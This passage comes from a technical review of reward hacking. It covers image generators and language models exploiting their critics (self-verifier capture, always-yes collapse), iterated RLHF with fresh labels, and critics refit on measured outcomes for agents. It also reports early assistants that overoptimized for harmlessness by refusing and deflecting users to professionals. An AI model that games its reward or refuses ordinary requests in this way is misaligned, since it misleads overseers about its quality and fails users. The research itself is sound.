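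None of the outside measures affected training in these runs. One was Chen and Pan's average of the scores from three models, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward. The others were GenEval and DPG-Bench, two benchmarks that test whether images follow their prompts. The table shows the change in GenEval score and the variety among images for the same prompt, with the original model's variety set to 1.

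| Critic | Weights | GenEval change (points) | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Semantic | Shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Denoising | Frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Denoising | Shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

With both semantic critics, the critic's own score rose while the panel's score fell. Chen and Pan call this self-verifier capture. The loss of 7.6 points with a frozen critic must come from exploiting its errors, since the critic never changed. The images still looked normal and stayed within the range typical of the original model, but they strayed from their prompts. In one, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and in another, a white truck became a van.

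Training with the denoising critic reduced variety much more but barely affected GenEval, so neither reinforcement learning in general nor a loss of variety explains the damage. This control is limited, however, because the denoising score rose by only 0.2 during training, compared with 3.79 for the shared semantic critic. It shows little about what would happen if a policy raised the denoising score substantially.

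To detect rewriting, Chen and Pan assembled 300 prompts before training, each with one matching and one non-matching latent, and had the critic score these same pairs throughout. The frozen critic's AUC, the probability that it ranks the matching latent higher, necessarily stayed at 0.812. The shared critic's AUC fell to a median of 0.630 across five runs, so its error rate on these pairs rose from 19% to 37%. Its AUC was lowest on near misses, at 0.585, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

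Sharing weights also widened the gap between the critic's scores and the panel's. Chen and Pan measured this gap as the change in the critic's score minus the change in the panel's, each in standard deviations of the original model's scores. The gap was larger in all five runs with a shared critic than in any of the five with a frozen one. If sharing made no difference, the probability of this result would be 1 in 252.

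Most of the loss in actual quality occurred even when the critic was frozen and the policy could not change it. The GenEval loss with the frozen critic was about four-fifths of the loss with the shared one.

The frozen critic also became stale. Chen and Pan measured its agreement with the panel on the policy's current images using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two scorers rank images identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over the run, as the policy moved to d = 3.5 from the base policy, or about 12 nats. The critic's score on the 300 fixed pairs did not change during the run, so a developer who tested it only on those pairs would have missed the decline.

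The drop in correlation may overstate how much accuracy the critic lost. Training pushes every image towards a high score, and when scores span a narrower range, small errors change their order more easily. But the policy was still getting worse, since its GenEval score, which doesn't depend on this correlation, also fell.

### Five rounds of refitting on self-made labels

If a frozen critic becomes less accurate as the policy changes, an obvious response is to refit it on the policy's current images. Chen and Pan tested the version that requires the least labeling effort, in which the critic supplies its own labels.

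Chen and Pan trained the policy for five rounds of 2,000 steps each. After each of the first four rounds, the current policy generated images, the critic labelled them, and Chen and Pan updated the critic on those labels, then froze it again for the next round. They tracked the critic's agreement with the outside panel throughout training and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

Each refit raised the critic's agreement with the panel, but agreement declined again during the round. It peaked at a median of 0.50 after the first refit, below the original critic's 0.76 at the start of training. The peak fell with every further refit and reached 0.19 after the fourth. By then, a newly refit critic agreed with the panel about as well as the original frozen critic had after 2,000 steps.

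The test did not include a critic refit on the panel's labels or one kept frozen for all 10,000 steps. It therefore shows that self-labelling failed to restore the critic, but not how much outside labels would have helped or whether self-labelling was worse than leaving the critic frozen. The later images may simply have been harder to judge. The panel's accuracy could also have declined as the images changed, because its models are frozen.

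### Why self-made labels contain no evidence about the error

Suppose the household assistant's critic gives a confident answer a 70% chance of beating a careful one, while human raters prefer the confident answer only 40% of the time. The company refits the critic on 1,000 new pairs of this kind. What the critic learns depends on who labels them:

- If the labels are random draws from the critic's own probabilities, about 700 favour the confident answer. The refit critic learns 70% again.
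- If each label is whichever answer the critic considers more likely to win, all 1,000 favour the confident answer. The refit critic becomes almost certain of its mistake.
- If human raters supply the labels, about 400 favour the confident answer. The refit critic learns 40%, which corrects the error.

Labels that a critic generates itself cannot show where it was wrong, however many there are. The old critic and the new answers determine the labels, or their probabilities, so the labels reflect true quality only to the extent that the old critic already did. New answers from the current policy give the critic information about what the policy now produces, but not about which of those answers are good.

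The recorded rewards in a fixed dataset can at least contradict the critic. A self-made label never can.

Temporary recoveries are consistent with this argument, because a refit can help a critic apply what it has already learned. For example, if its confident labels on the new images are mostly right, training on them may improve its scores for similar images where it had been unsure. That might explain why the critic rebounded in Chen and Pan's test and why the rebounds shrank, since this kind of training depends on most of the labels being right. However, Chen and Pan did not examine the cause.

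### Outside scores on one image in sixteen

Chen and Pan's repair deals with rewriting and exploitation separately. To prevent rewriting, they let the critic share the policy's weights for the first 250 steps, so it can follow the policy's early changes, and then freeze it. Weight sharing had widened the gap between the critic's score and the panel's, and the repair removed 89% of that increase. But the panel's score still fell by 0.54, about as much as with a critic frozen from the start.

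To counter exploitation, Chen and Pan decoded some of the images, had the outside panel score them, and used these scores in training in place of the critic's own. The table shows how the panel's average score changed over training, in units based on the spread of scores for the original model's images. Chen and Pan counted a fall of up to 0.17 as no real loss.

| Share of images with outside scores | Locked critic | Shared critic |
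|---|---|---|
| None | −0.54 | −1.19 |
| 1 in 64 | −0.36 | −0.98 |
| 1 in 16 | −0.03 | −0.59 |
| 1 in 4 | +0.14 | −0.27 |

With a locked critic, outside scores for one image in sixteen were enough. With a shared critic, even one in four was not.

The full method also chooses which images to send to the panel. After the lock, the policy's current weights still define a live critic, and the method compares its scores with the locked critic's. When the two have drifted unusually far apart, it sends the panel the three images out of 12 that the live critic rates highest relative to the locked one, then uses the panel's scores to adjust the rewards for the other nine. With a budget of one image in sixteen, this happens on about a quarter of the training steps and uses about 1,300 panel scores per run. A company could pay people to rate that many images, although Chen and Pan trained only with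 automatic scores.

The critic also scores each latent at several noise levels instead of once, so a quirk of the finished image is less likely to earn a high reward. The next table gives each resulting model's GenEval score, on a scale of 0 to 100, and its time per training step.

| Source of the reward | Share scored from outside | GenEval | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | – | 49.5 | – |
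| Locked critic alone | None | 44.9 | 2.51 |
| Locked critic and panel | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 2.64 |
| Same, with several noise levels | 1 in 16 | 58.5 | 2.88 |
| Full method | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 2.91 |
| Panel alone | All | 51.5 | 7.43 |
| Separate vision-language model alone | All | 56.0 | 10.38 |

The outside scores helped most, adding 9.5 points to the locked critic's result. Scoring at several noise levels added another 4.1 points, and choosing the images carefully added 1.7.

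Using the panel to score every image produced a worse model than using it for one image in sixteen. The panel's own score rose by 1.39 when it supplied every reward and by only 0.34 under the full method, but the GenEval result was better under the full method. The policy overoptimized against the panel, which is a frozen critic with its own errors. Using an outside scorer sparingly saves time and also limits how hard the policy optimizes against it.

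Chen and Pan also tried a KL penalty instead of outside scores, with five runs at each of seven strengths. No run both kept the drop in the panel's score within 0.17 and matched the repaired model's gain in self-reward. However, these runs used the shared critic, so they were subject to rewriting as well as exploitation. The test also treats a rise in the critic's own score as evidence of learning, which is questionable when the reliability of that score is in doubt.

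The failure and the repair both carried over to Show-o2, a smaller model with a different design. Its GenEval score fell from 73.0 to 69.4 with the locked critic alone and rose to 79.2 with the full method. However, both models are image generators that work on continuous latents, which scoring at several noise levels requires. Chen and Pan expect the locking and the outside scoring to apply to models that generate their output piece by piece, as language models do, but they did not test this. They also did not run the repair for longer than 2,000 steps, so they have not tested it under conditions like those of the five-round test.

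Most of the evidence also uses automatic scorers as the standard. A small blind study with three human raters and 100 prompts supports the main comparisons. Excluding ties, the raters judged that the original model followed the prompt better than the frozen-critic model in 68% of comparisons and better than the shared-critic model in 74%. They preferred the full method to training on the vision-language model's scores in 61%. The study did not cover the refit test, which still depends entirely on the panel.

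### The same failure in a language model

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied a self-rewarding loop for instructions that a program can check. A prompt might ask for exactly three bullet points, a mention of vinegar and no use of the word "bleach". A separate language model turned each prompt into a checklist in advance, and the critic judged, yes or no, whether a response met each item. The response's reward depended on the share of items it passed.

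The policy was Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. The gold score came from IFEval, a benchmark that uses exact rules to check whether an answer meets each requirement. When the policy also served as the critic, with no safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

Dash and colleagues use the term "always-yes collapse" for the failure in which the critic comes to approve every answer. When the policy and critic share weights, training can raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the critic more likely to approve them, and nothing in the objective favours the first. The two also start with the same blind spots, so the answers the policy is most likely to produce may be ones the critic overrates. Once this happens, all answers get the same reward, so training has no basis for preferring one over another.

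Using a frozen copy of the original policy as the critic avoided a collapse over 200 steps but brought no improvement, with the score ending at 73.83%. In Chen and Pan's image experiment, a frozen critic caused a substantial loss, so the effect of freezing is inconsistent across tasks and training lengths.

To stabilize the shared version, Dash and colleagues trained the model as critic and policy at the same time. Some of the critic's training labels were gold labels, known to be correct. Others, called replay labels, came from the critic's own repeated votes on current answers. An item was labeled as passed if at least 75% of the votes were yes, as failed if at most 37.5% were, and got no replay label otherwise. A penalty also reduced the critic's tendency to vote yes on items with mixed votes in answers that had not passed the whole checklist.

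| Training setup | IFEval after 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.89 |
| Gold labels, 3 votes per item, strong penalty | 74.77 |
| Same, with a weaker penalty | 75.56 |
| Gold and replay labels, 3 votes | 76.27 |
| Gold and replay labels, 8 votes | 77.02 |

The critic's own replay labels can help even if they add no evidence, because a majority of several votes can be more accurate than a single vote. If each vote is right 70% of the time and the votes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, and training on the majority moves single votes closer to that level. When the critic is consistently wrong, the majority is less accurate than a single vote. For example, if the critic wrongly votes yes on an item 80% of the time, the majority is wrong 90% of the time. Replay can therefore reduce the critic's random noise but may strengthen its consistent errors,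 which the gold labels have to correct.

The differences between the stabilized versions are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 76% has a standard error of about 1.8 points if the model answers each prompt once. The stabilized runs also lasted only 100 steps, while the collapse developed over 400, so they show that the model can improve for a while but not that the safeguards prevent a later collapse.

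Separate critics produced much larger gains. The policy reached 82.4% after 200 steps with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as the critic, and 84.0% with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. In a test on the original policy's answers, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly approved about 28% of the requirements that an answer had failed, but training the policy could not make it more lenient.

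## Iterated RLHF with fresh outside labels each round

People can contradict the critic in a way that self-made labels cannot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against a reward model that has learned to predict people's comparisons. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy in many small steps, so improvement and distillation happen together. Iterated RLHF repeats this procedure, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers before each round. Reward models trained on human comparisons were still in use in 2026 for open-ended tasks whose answers no program can check, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026).

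Fresh labels help most where the policy has been exploiting the critic. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy trained against it will probably produce more and more apologies. If raters then compare pairs of the new answers, they can prefer the less apologetic ones, and the next critic learns from their choices.

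### Fresh comparisons at Anthropic and Meta

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic adopted this practice after testing how far they could trust their reward models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), they split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They optimized a policy against the first model and scored it with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model scored the policy lower than the first did.

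Bai and colleagues attributed the problem to having too little data about high-scoring answers. To fix this, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a policy gives, which would also narrow the range of answers in the new comparisons, so they collected comparisons from several policies, saved at different stages of training and from different rounds.

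Even after training on all this data, the reward model ranked later answers less accurately. It agreed with the raters on 74% of held-out pairs from the early models, 70% of pairs from models that used best-of-n, and 67% of pairs from the RLHF policies. Guessing would give 50% in each case. So fresh labels don't guarantee that a critic will be as accurate on new answers as on old ones, which is consistent with the error bounds discussed earlier.

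Meta ran a larger version of the loop for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes weekly batches of comparisons, more than 1.4 million in total, and five successive versions of the policy. Each improvement in the policy changed the kind of answers it gave, and a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so Meta collected comparisons on the latest models' answers before each new version. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the later Llama 3 also went through several stages of selecting answers and retraining.

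Until the fourth version, Meta's loop was close to the household assistant's, with best-of-n selection and distillation. After that, Touvron and colleagues added a PPO stage on top. In the best-of-n stage, the largest model (70 billion parameters) wrote the answers, and smaller models also trained on the best answers.

The third version was trained only on answers sampled from the second, and it was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues suspected forgetting, the loss of an ability that recent training examples no longer exercise. They added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training set and report that this fixed the problem, though they give no figures. A more accurate critic might not have prevented the loss, because a critic can only rank answers the policy still produces.

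To check for overoptimization, Meta also scored its models with a more general reward model trained on public comparison data. It saw no divergence from this model's scores and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. The check was not fully independent because Meta's own reward models had also trained partly on public comparisons. There is some reason for caution, since Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT was smaller when GPT-4 judged than when Meta's reward models did. Llama 2 still won more than 60% of the time under GPT-4.

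### The predicted benefit of k refits

Gao and colleagues used the reinforcement-learning curve from their frozen-critic experiments, R = d(α − β log d), to estimate how much refitting should help. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, and new labels restore the critic before each one. Each round then covers a distance of d/k and adds

(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)).

Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, the k rounds together give

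R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The refits have added βd log k to the gold score.

The added term contains β but not α. In Gao and colleagues' interpretation, regressional error lowers α because optimization selects for the critic's noise from the start, while β mostly reflects extremal error, which appears as the policy leaves the critic's training data. Under this model, refitting the critic reduces only extremal error and would make no difference if β were zero.

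With α = 1, β = 0.5 and a total distance of 7.39, whose natural logarithm is 2, one round gives 7.39 × (1 − 0.5 × 2) = 0, so all the early gains are lost. Four rounds of about 1.85 each give 5.1 in total.

| Rounds | Length of each round | Gold score at total distance 7.39 | Best score at any distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.39 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3.69 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
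| 16 | 0.46 | 10.2 | 21.7 |

The last column grows in proportion to k because the formula is k times the one-round curve at a distance of d/k. A single round peaks at d = 2.72 with a score of 1.36. Each extra refit allows another step of 2.72 and another gain of 1.36, so a hundred rounds would reach 136. The formula probably doesn't hold for that many rounds, because Gao and colleagues scale gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, and advice about wine stains is unlikely to be 136 standard deviations better than average.

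Even at a fixed distance, the predicted gain eventually exceeds what is possible as rounds are added. If gold scores are normally distributed, the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived allows a policy at d = 7.39 to gain at most √2 × 7.39, or about 10.4, with a perfect critic. The formula exceeds that limit at 17 rounds because the one-round curve has infinite slope at the start, which overstates the gain from very short rounds. Gao and colleagues warn that the prediction can hold only up to some number of rounds. They also tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which would cap the total gain at αd for any number of rounds, but that version extrapolated worse to unseen distances.

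Their derivation rests on two assumptions. The first is that distances add up across rounds. This is reasonable for reinforcement learning, where they found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grows roughly linearly. The assumption fails for best-of-n. One round of best-of-16 takes the policy to d = 1.35, and two rounds take it to 2.13, less than the 2.70 that adding the distances would give.

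Counting rounds is simpler for the household assistant. On the best-of-n curve used earlier, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first round of best-of-16 added 0.90. If each refit fully restored that curve, four rounds would add 3.6, compared with a total gain of only 0.65 after four rounds against the frozen critic.

The estimate's other assumption, that α and β stay the same in every round, is harder to believe. A policy that already writes good answers has less room to improve, and Bai and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that its critic will be worse at ranking those answers. Keeping the old labels helps the critic, however, because each new one then trains on more data than the last.

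### Four rounds with a small language model

Gao and colleagues left experiments on repeated rounds for future work. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human raters and supplied the gold score.

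In each round, the previous round's policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled which was better. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model on these comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint each round. They then optimized the policy for 6,000 steps using PPO and a weak KL penalty. Every 300 steps, they compared the proxy and gold scores on 2,000 prompts that neither model had been trained on. They ran most versions of the loop with eight random seeds.

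The best version pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted from the base policy each round. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round, and the gold score at a given KL rose. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and fell below zero, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every version tested. These diminishing returns are consistent with the log k formula, which predicts that, at a fixed distance, the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. They are evidence against the best attainable score growing in proportion to k. The models' small size may also have limited the gains, since 160-million-parameter critics did better than 70-million-parameter ones.

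Averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most to the next improvement step. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of the two scores, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, the mismatch fell as the policy's answers came to resemble those in the critic's training data, then rose again at higher KL. The rise was fastest in the first round. New labels therefore shifted the region in which the critic was accurate, but enough further optimization still took the policy outside it.

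### Fresher labels or more labels

By the fourth round, the pooled critic had four times as many comparisons as the first critic, so it might have succeeded as much because it had more labels as because the labels were fresh. Two other versions kept the number of comparisons at 1,000. All the policies in this table started from the base policy.

| Critic | Comparisons | Policies that wrote the answers | Result |
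|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,000 | Base policy | Gold score collapses at high KL |
| Fourth round, latest labels only | 1,000 | Third-round policy | Large improvement, no collapse |
| Fourth round, fixed-size sample | 1,000 | Equal shares from all four labelling rounds | Slightly better than latest only |
| Fourth round, pooled | 4,000 | All four labelling rounds | Best, especially from 50 to 200 nats |

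The first two rows use the same number of labels and differ only in where the answers came from, so fresh labels help by themselves. However, the second row has four seeds instead of eight.

The last two rows suggest that quantity helps as well. Its effect may be unusually large here because pooling took the critic past about 2,000 comparisons in the second round, and Gao and colleagues had found that critics trained on fewer than that barely beat chance. That threshold does not carry over exactly, since Wolf and colleagues' first critic clearly learned something from 1,000. A company that collects 100,000 comparisons per round might gain much less from keeping its old comparisons.

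No version trained a critic on 4,000 comparisons of the base policy's answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the pooled critic's advantage over the first critic came from fresh labels and how much came from having more labels.

Restarting from the base policy each round also gives old labels a use they might not otherwise have. As the new policy trains toward higher-scoring answers, it produces kinds of answers that earlier policies wrote. A critic trained only on the third-round policy's answers may rank these poorly. That could explain why sampling labels evenly across rounds did slightly better than using only the latest ones.

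Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old critics instead of the old data. They averaged the critics' scores, averaged their weights, or used the lowest score any critic gave. With 70-million-parameter critics, averaging scores or weights did about as well as using the latest critic alone. With 160-million-parameter critics, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. Both methods require running every past critic on every answer, so they need more compute with each round.

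Bai and colleagues had already separated the effect of fresher data from the effect of more data, using human raters and much larger models of 52 billion parameters. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers, and another on the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the early models, the best-of-n models and the RLHF policies. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the answers of the policy trained against the reward model with mixed data.

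This result is harder to dismiss as an artefact of small models or a synthetic gold score. However, the mixture was more varied as well as fresher, and the two policies were trained on partly different prompts because the prompts came from the comparison data. The experiment also compared only two runs, so it doesn't measure how the benefit changes over many rounds.

### Starting again from the base policy

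In Wolf and colleagues' best version, only the labelled answers carry over from earlier policies. Each round trains a new policy against a better critic, so the policy never builds on progress from earlier rounds. Bai and colleagues likewise trained a new policy each round. Llama 2 seems instead to have followed the pattern of *Beyond Human Data*, in which the effects of earlier selection carry over. Each version started from the base model but trained on answers from more recent versions.

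Restarting the policy each round makes the loop safer partly by removing the compounding that makes repeated selection powerful. Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that every round begins where the last one ended, so the narrowing gap between proxy and gold scores with restarts does not test it.

Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the last policy, which worked worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Prolonged training had also made its answers less varied, which left PPO with few alternatives to reinforce. As a compromise, they tried starting each round from weights partway between the previous round's initial and final weights. This improved steadily on average but remained worse than restarting, and the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

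The continuing policy was at a disadvantage because its critics trained on fixed-size samples of labels instead of the full pool. That cannot be the whole explanation, since a restarted policy improved every round with the same kind of sample.

The failure more likely came from the length of the rounds. Gao and colleagues considered splitting a fixed distance into k short rounds, but Wolf and colleagues ran every round for 6,000 steps. Under the formula, k rounds that each cover the full distance d give k times the one-round score at d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, each round of length 7.39 adds nothing, and each round of length 10 loses about 1.5. So the failure is roughly what the formula would predict for rounds that run past the point where gains turn into losses. A proper test would continue from the last policy but stop each round before its score peaks, which happens at a distance of about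 2.7 in this example. Wolf and colleagues conclude that early stopping matters more when the policy does not restart.

Fresh labels may also do little to correct a flaw that has spread to every answer. Suppose an overoptimized assistant opens every answer with three apologies. Raters who see only these answers cannot choose one without apologies, so the new critic learns little about whether apologies are bad. Older comparisons can fill this gap, as can restarting the policy, because a restarted policy still writes answers without apologies.

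If the base policy is weak and good behaviour requires several stages of learning, a restarted policy has to relearn the early stages each round before it can attempt anything new. Wolf and colleagues accept that restarting limits how far the policy can improve. They expect the compromise to become more competitive as critics get larger, because policies overoptimize less severely against larger critics, which leaves a better policy to continue from.

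### Later rounds in larger models

Gains also shrink in published results with stronger models, though not consistently. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) ran several preference-training methods for three rounds, using a new portion of the prompts in each round. DPO, XPO and SimPO are existing methods. The paper introduces POWER-DL, which is designed to resist reward hacking by using more robust rewards and adjusting labels during training. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, an instruction-following benchmark on which the initial model scored 23.0%.

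| Method | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 31.6 | 37.8 | 38.8 |
| XPO | 32.6 | 36.3 | 35.7 |
| SimPO | 28.7 | 28.9 | 32.6 |
| POWER-DL | 34.4 | 39.8 | 42.1 |

DPO gained 6.2 points in the second round and 1.0 in the third, while most of SimPO's gain after the first round came in the third. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0 with a correction for answer length, POWER-DL gained more in the third round than in the second. A plateau after two or three rounds is therefore common but may depend on the training method. These methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, so their results are only indirect evidence about refitting one.

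There is also no general guarantee that repeated refits will converge. Wolf and colleagues borrow the idea of performative stability from research on predictions that influence what they predict. A critic is stable if optimizing a policy against it and then refitting it on that policy's answers would leave it unchanged. A known theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a critic if, among other conditions, small changes in the critic cause only small changes in the policy's answers. PPO generally violates this condition because a slight change in the critic's scores can make a completely different kind of answer the highest-scoring one.

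A stable critic could still be wrong about answers that its policy never produces. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that refitting the critic can reinforce the errors that the policy exploits, even when the labels are correct. The policy determines which answers the next critic learns from, but ordinary training ignores this influence and treats the current critic as fixed.

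They work out what a policy would maximize if it took the influence into account. The result is the critic's score plus a correction for how training on an answer would change the next critic. In a simplified form, the correction is

−(r − U) × g²,

where r is the critic's score, U is the answer's true value, and g² measures how strongly a training step on the answer would change its score. An overrated answer loses points and an underrated one gains them.

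True values are unavailable in practice, so Gauthier and colleagues estimate the correction from the last two critics. If an answer scored 8 before the latest refit on new labels and 6 after it, the earlier score was probably too high, and the correction lowers the new score further. The correction depends on the labels being right. If a confident tone misleads raters, each refit raises the scores of confident answers, and the correction would raise them further.

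The first experiment used a small neural network as the critic and trained it on exact true values. The true value had a single sharp peak in a ten-dimensional action space. At each of 4,000 iterations, the policy took 15 improvement steps and the critic trained on 50 recent samples, five of them new. The ordinary loop moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while the corrected loop reached it. Larger critics could substantially improve the ordinary loop, and it was most likely to fail when the critic was too small to represent the true values.

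Fresh labels may fail because the critic has too little capacity. If it cannot fit every region, each refit makes it more accurate where the latest data lie and less accurate elsewhere. The policy can then move to a region that the critic no longer represents well. The small store of samples may have made this worse by discarding old evidence, which is another reason to pool labels if the critic has enough capacity to learn from them.

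Gauthier and colleagues ran a language-model test with Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight answers, the critic chose one, and the policy trained on it. A frozen model from the same family supplied the labels. To save computation, the researchers retrained only the critic's final layer, which also limited how much the critic could learn.

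A separate model then judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The version that estimated its correction from successive critics beat the ordinary loop 242 to 201, with 374 ties. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. A version that consulted the labelling model while choosing answers won 440 to 256, but the extra outside information may account for some of that lead.

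These win rates compare refit loops only with one another, not with the original model or a loop with a frozen critic. They suggest that ordinary refitting could be improved, but not that it made this language model worse. The experiment also used a policy only modestly larger than Wolf and colleagues' and a critic whose learning was far more constrained, so it does not show how their results would change at the scale of Llama 2.

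### What the raters compare

Fresh human labels are expensive, and many research groups replace the raters with another model. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report in *RLHF Workflow* that training on new answers in each round is widely found to beat training on a fixed dataset by a large margin. They could not collect human feedback throughout training, so they trained a preference model on public comparisons and used its judgements instead. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tries to correct the reward model for distribution shift without new answers or labels.

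A labelling model that never changes is a frozen critic. The policy does not train on its scores directly, but each refit brings the working critic's scores closer to the labelling model's, including the wrong ones. If the refits work perfectly, the policy ends up optimizing against the labelling model. Wolf and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, because a shrinking gap between proxy and gold scores shows only that the small critic's scores are getting closer to those of the 7-billion-parameter critic.

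Fresh labels from human raters can also leave important gaps in what the critic learns. In Bai and colleagues' work on harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and then chose the more harmful of two responses. The reward model learned a lot about what to avoid but little about how to handle a difficult request well. Refusing to answer was enough to earn a high score, and early policies overoptimized for harmlessness, telling users to seek professional help at almost any sign of displeasure.

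More comparisons of the same kind, even on the newest policy's answers, would have done little to correct this. Bai and colleagues partly fixed it by training on a larger share of ordinary helpfulness prompts. For later data collection, they planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response instead of the most harmful one.

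## Language agents and robots with a critic refit on measured outcomes

For some tasks, such as a robot folding a shirt, a developer can check whether an attempt succeeded without asking anyone which result they prefer. After each round, the developer runs the new policy many times, records which attempts succeeded, and refits the critic on those records. Self-play Go programs learn from game results in much the same way, but a robot's attempt can take minutes, and someone has to set up the next one.

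The loop still needs a critic because the result arrives only at the end. *π*0.6* (2025), an announcement of one such method by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives the example of a robot making espresso. If the robot picks up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) at a bad angle, it may struggle to fit it into the machine. A critic that scores every situation along the way can show that the chances of success dropped at the grasp, before the failure appeared.

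### Monte Carlo and bootstrapped targets

A Monte Carlo return is the total reward an attempt actually earned from a given step to its end. A critic trained on many such returns learns their average.

Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, and earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds. It starts by looking in the fridge. From there the current policy succeeds 30% of the time, but the old critic estimates 80%. A bootstrapped refit uses that estimate as the training target for the step that led to the fridge, so the critic learns to overrate that step too. A Monte Carlo refit instead uses the average reward from attempts that took the step. If there are 50 attempts, about 15 succeed, so the target is about 0.30.

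In the earlier derivation for offline learning, a bootstrapped critic's score contained the errors of every later step. A critic fitted to Monte Carlo returns has only its own fitting error at the step it scores:

Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) + ε(s, a).

The policy can still learn to choose steps where ε is large, but the scores no longer include errors from later steps.

The old critic affects which attempts end up in the data. But this usually helps the refit, because when the policy keeps trying a step that the old critic overrated, the data also includes that step's failures.

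Measured outcomes are noisy targets. A single attempt gives a target of 0 or 1 however good the step was, with a standard deviation of 0.46 in this example. Averaging 50 attempts reduces it to 0.06. Monte Carlo returns also depend only on the behaviour that produced them, so they cannot be used to combine the start of one attempt with the end of another, as bootstrapping did in the mazes. Each round is in effect the one-step method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, followed by new data collection.

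### Three rounds of AgentPRM

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) describes a loop of this kind called AgentPRM. A process reward model is a critic that scores each step of a task instead of only the final result. AgentPRM was tested on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores by issuing commands such as "go to shelf 1", with at most 30 actions per game. The policy and the critic were both fine-tuned from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and the base policy was trained by supervised fine-tuning.

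Each round has three stages. First, the current policy plays each training game several times, so that the same situations recur, and each attempt is recorded as a rollout. For every situation-action pair, the target is the average discounted return of the rollouts that passed through it. If the agent went to shelf 1 from the same situation in ten rollouts and solved the game in four, the target is about 0.4, ignoring the discount.

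A new critic then learns to predict these targets. In the third stage, the policy writes pairs of responses to the recorded situations, the critic ranks each pair, and online DPO makes the higher-ranked response more likely. A KL penalty keeps the new policy near the previous round's policy, whose rollouts trained the critic.

In this third stage, the critic ranks responses that are not carried out in the game, so an overrated action can become more common throughout a round before its consequences reach the critic's training data.

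The table gives results on 134 test games that differ from the training games. In the last column, the agent generates 16 responses at each turn and follows the one the critic scores highest. The first two rows of that column use the first critic, and each later row uses the critic most recently used to train that row's policy.

| Policy | Games solved (%) | Average actions per game | Games solved with best-of-16 (%) |
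|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 64.9 | 14.9 | 67.9 |
| After round 1 | 73.9 | 14.0 | 84.3 |
| After round 2 | 85.8 | 12.6 | 88.8 |
| After round 3 | 88.1 | 12.7 | 91.0 |

The policy solved 12 more of the 134 games after the first round, 16 more after the second and three more after the third. The last gain could easily be chance. Choudhury suspects that the small model had reached the limit of its capacity.

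The first critic was still useful after the policy had trained against it. Using it again for best-of-16 selection raised success from 73.9% to 84.3%. By the third round, the same kind of selection added only 2.9 points.

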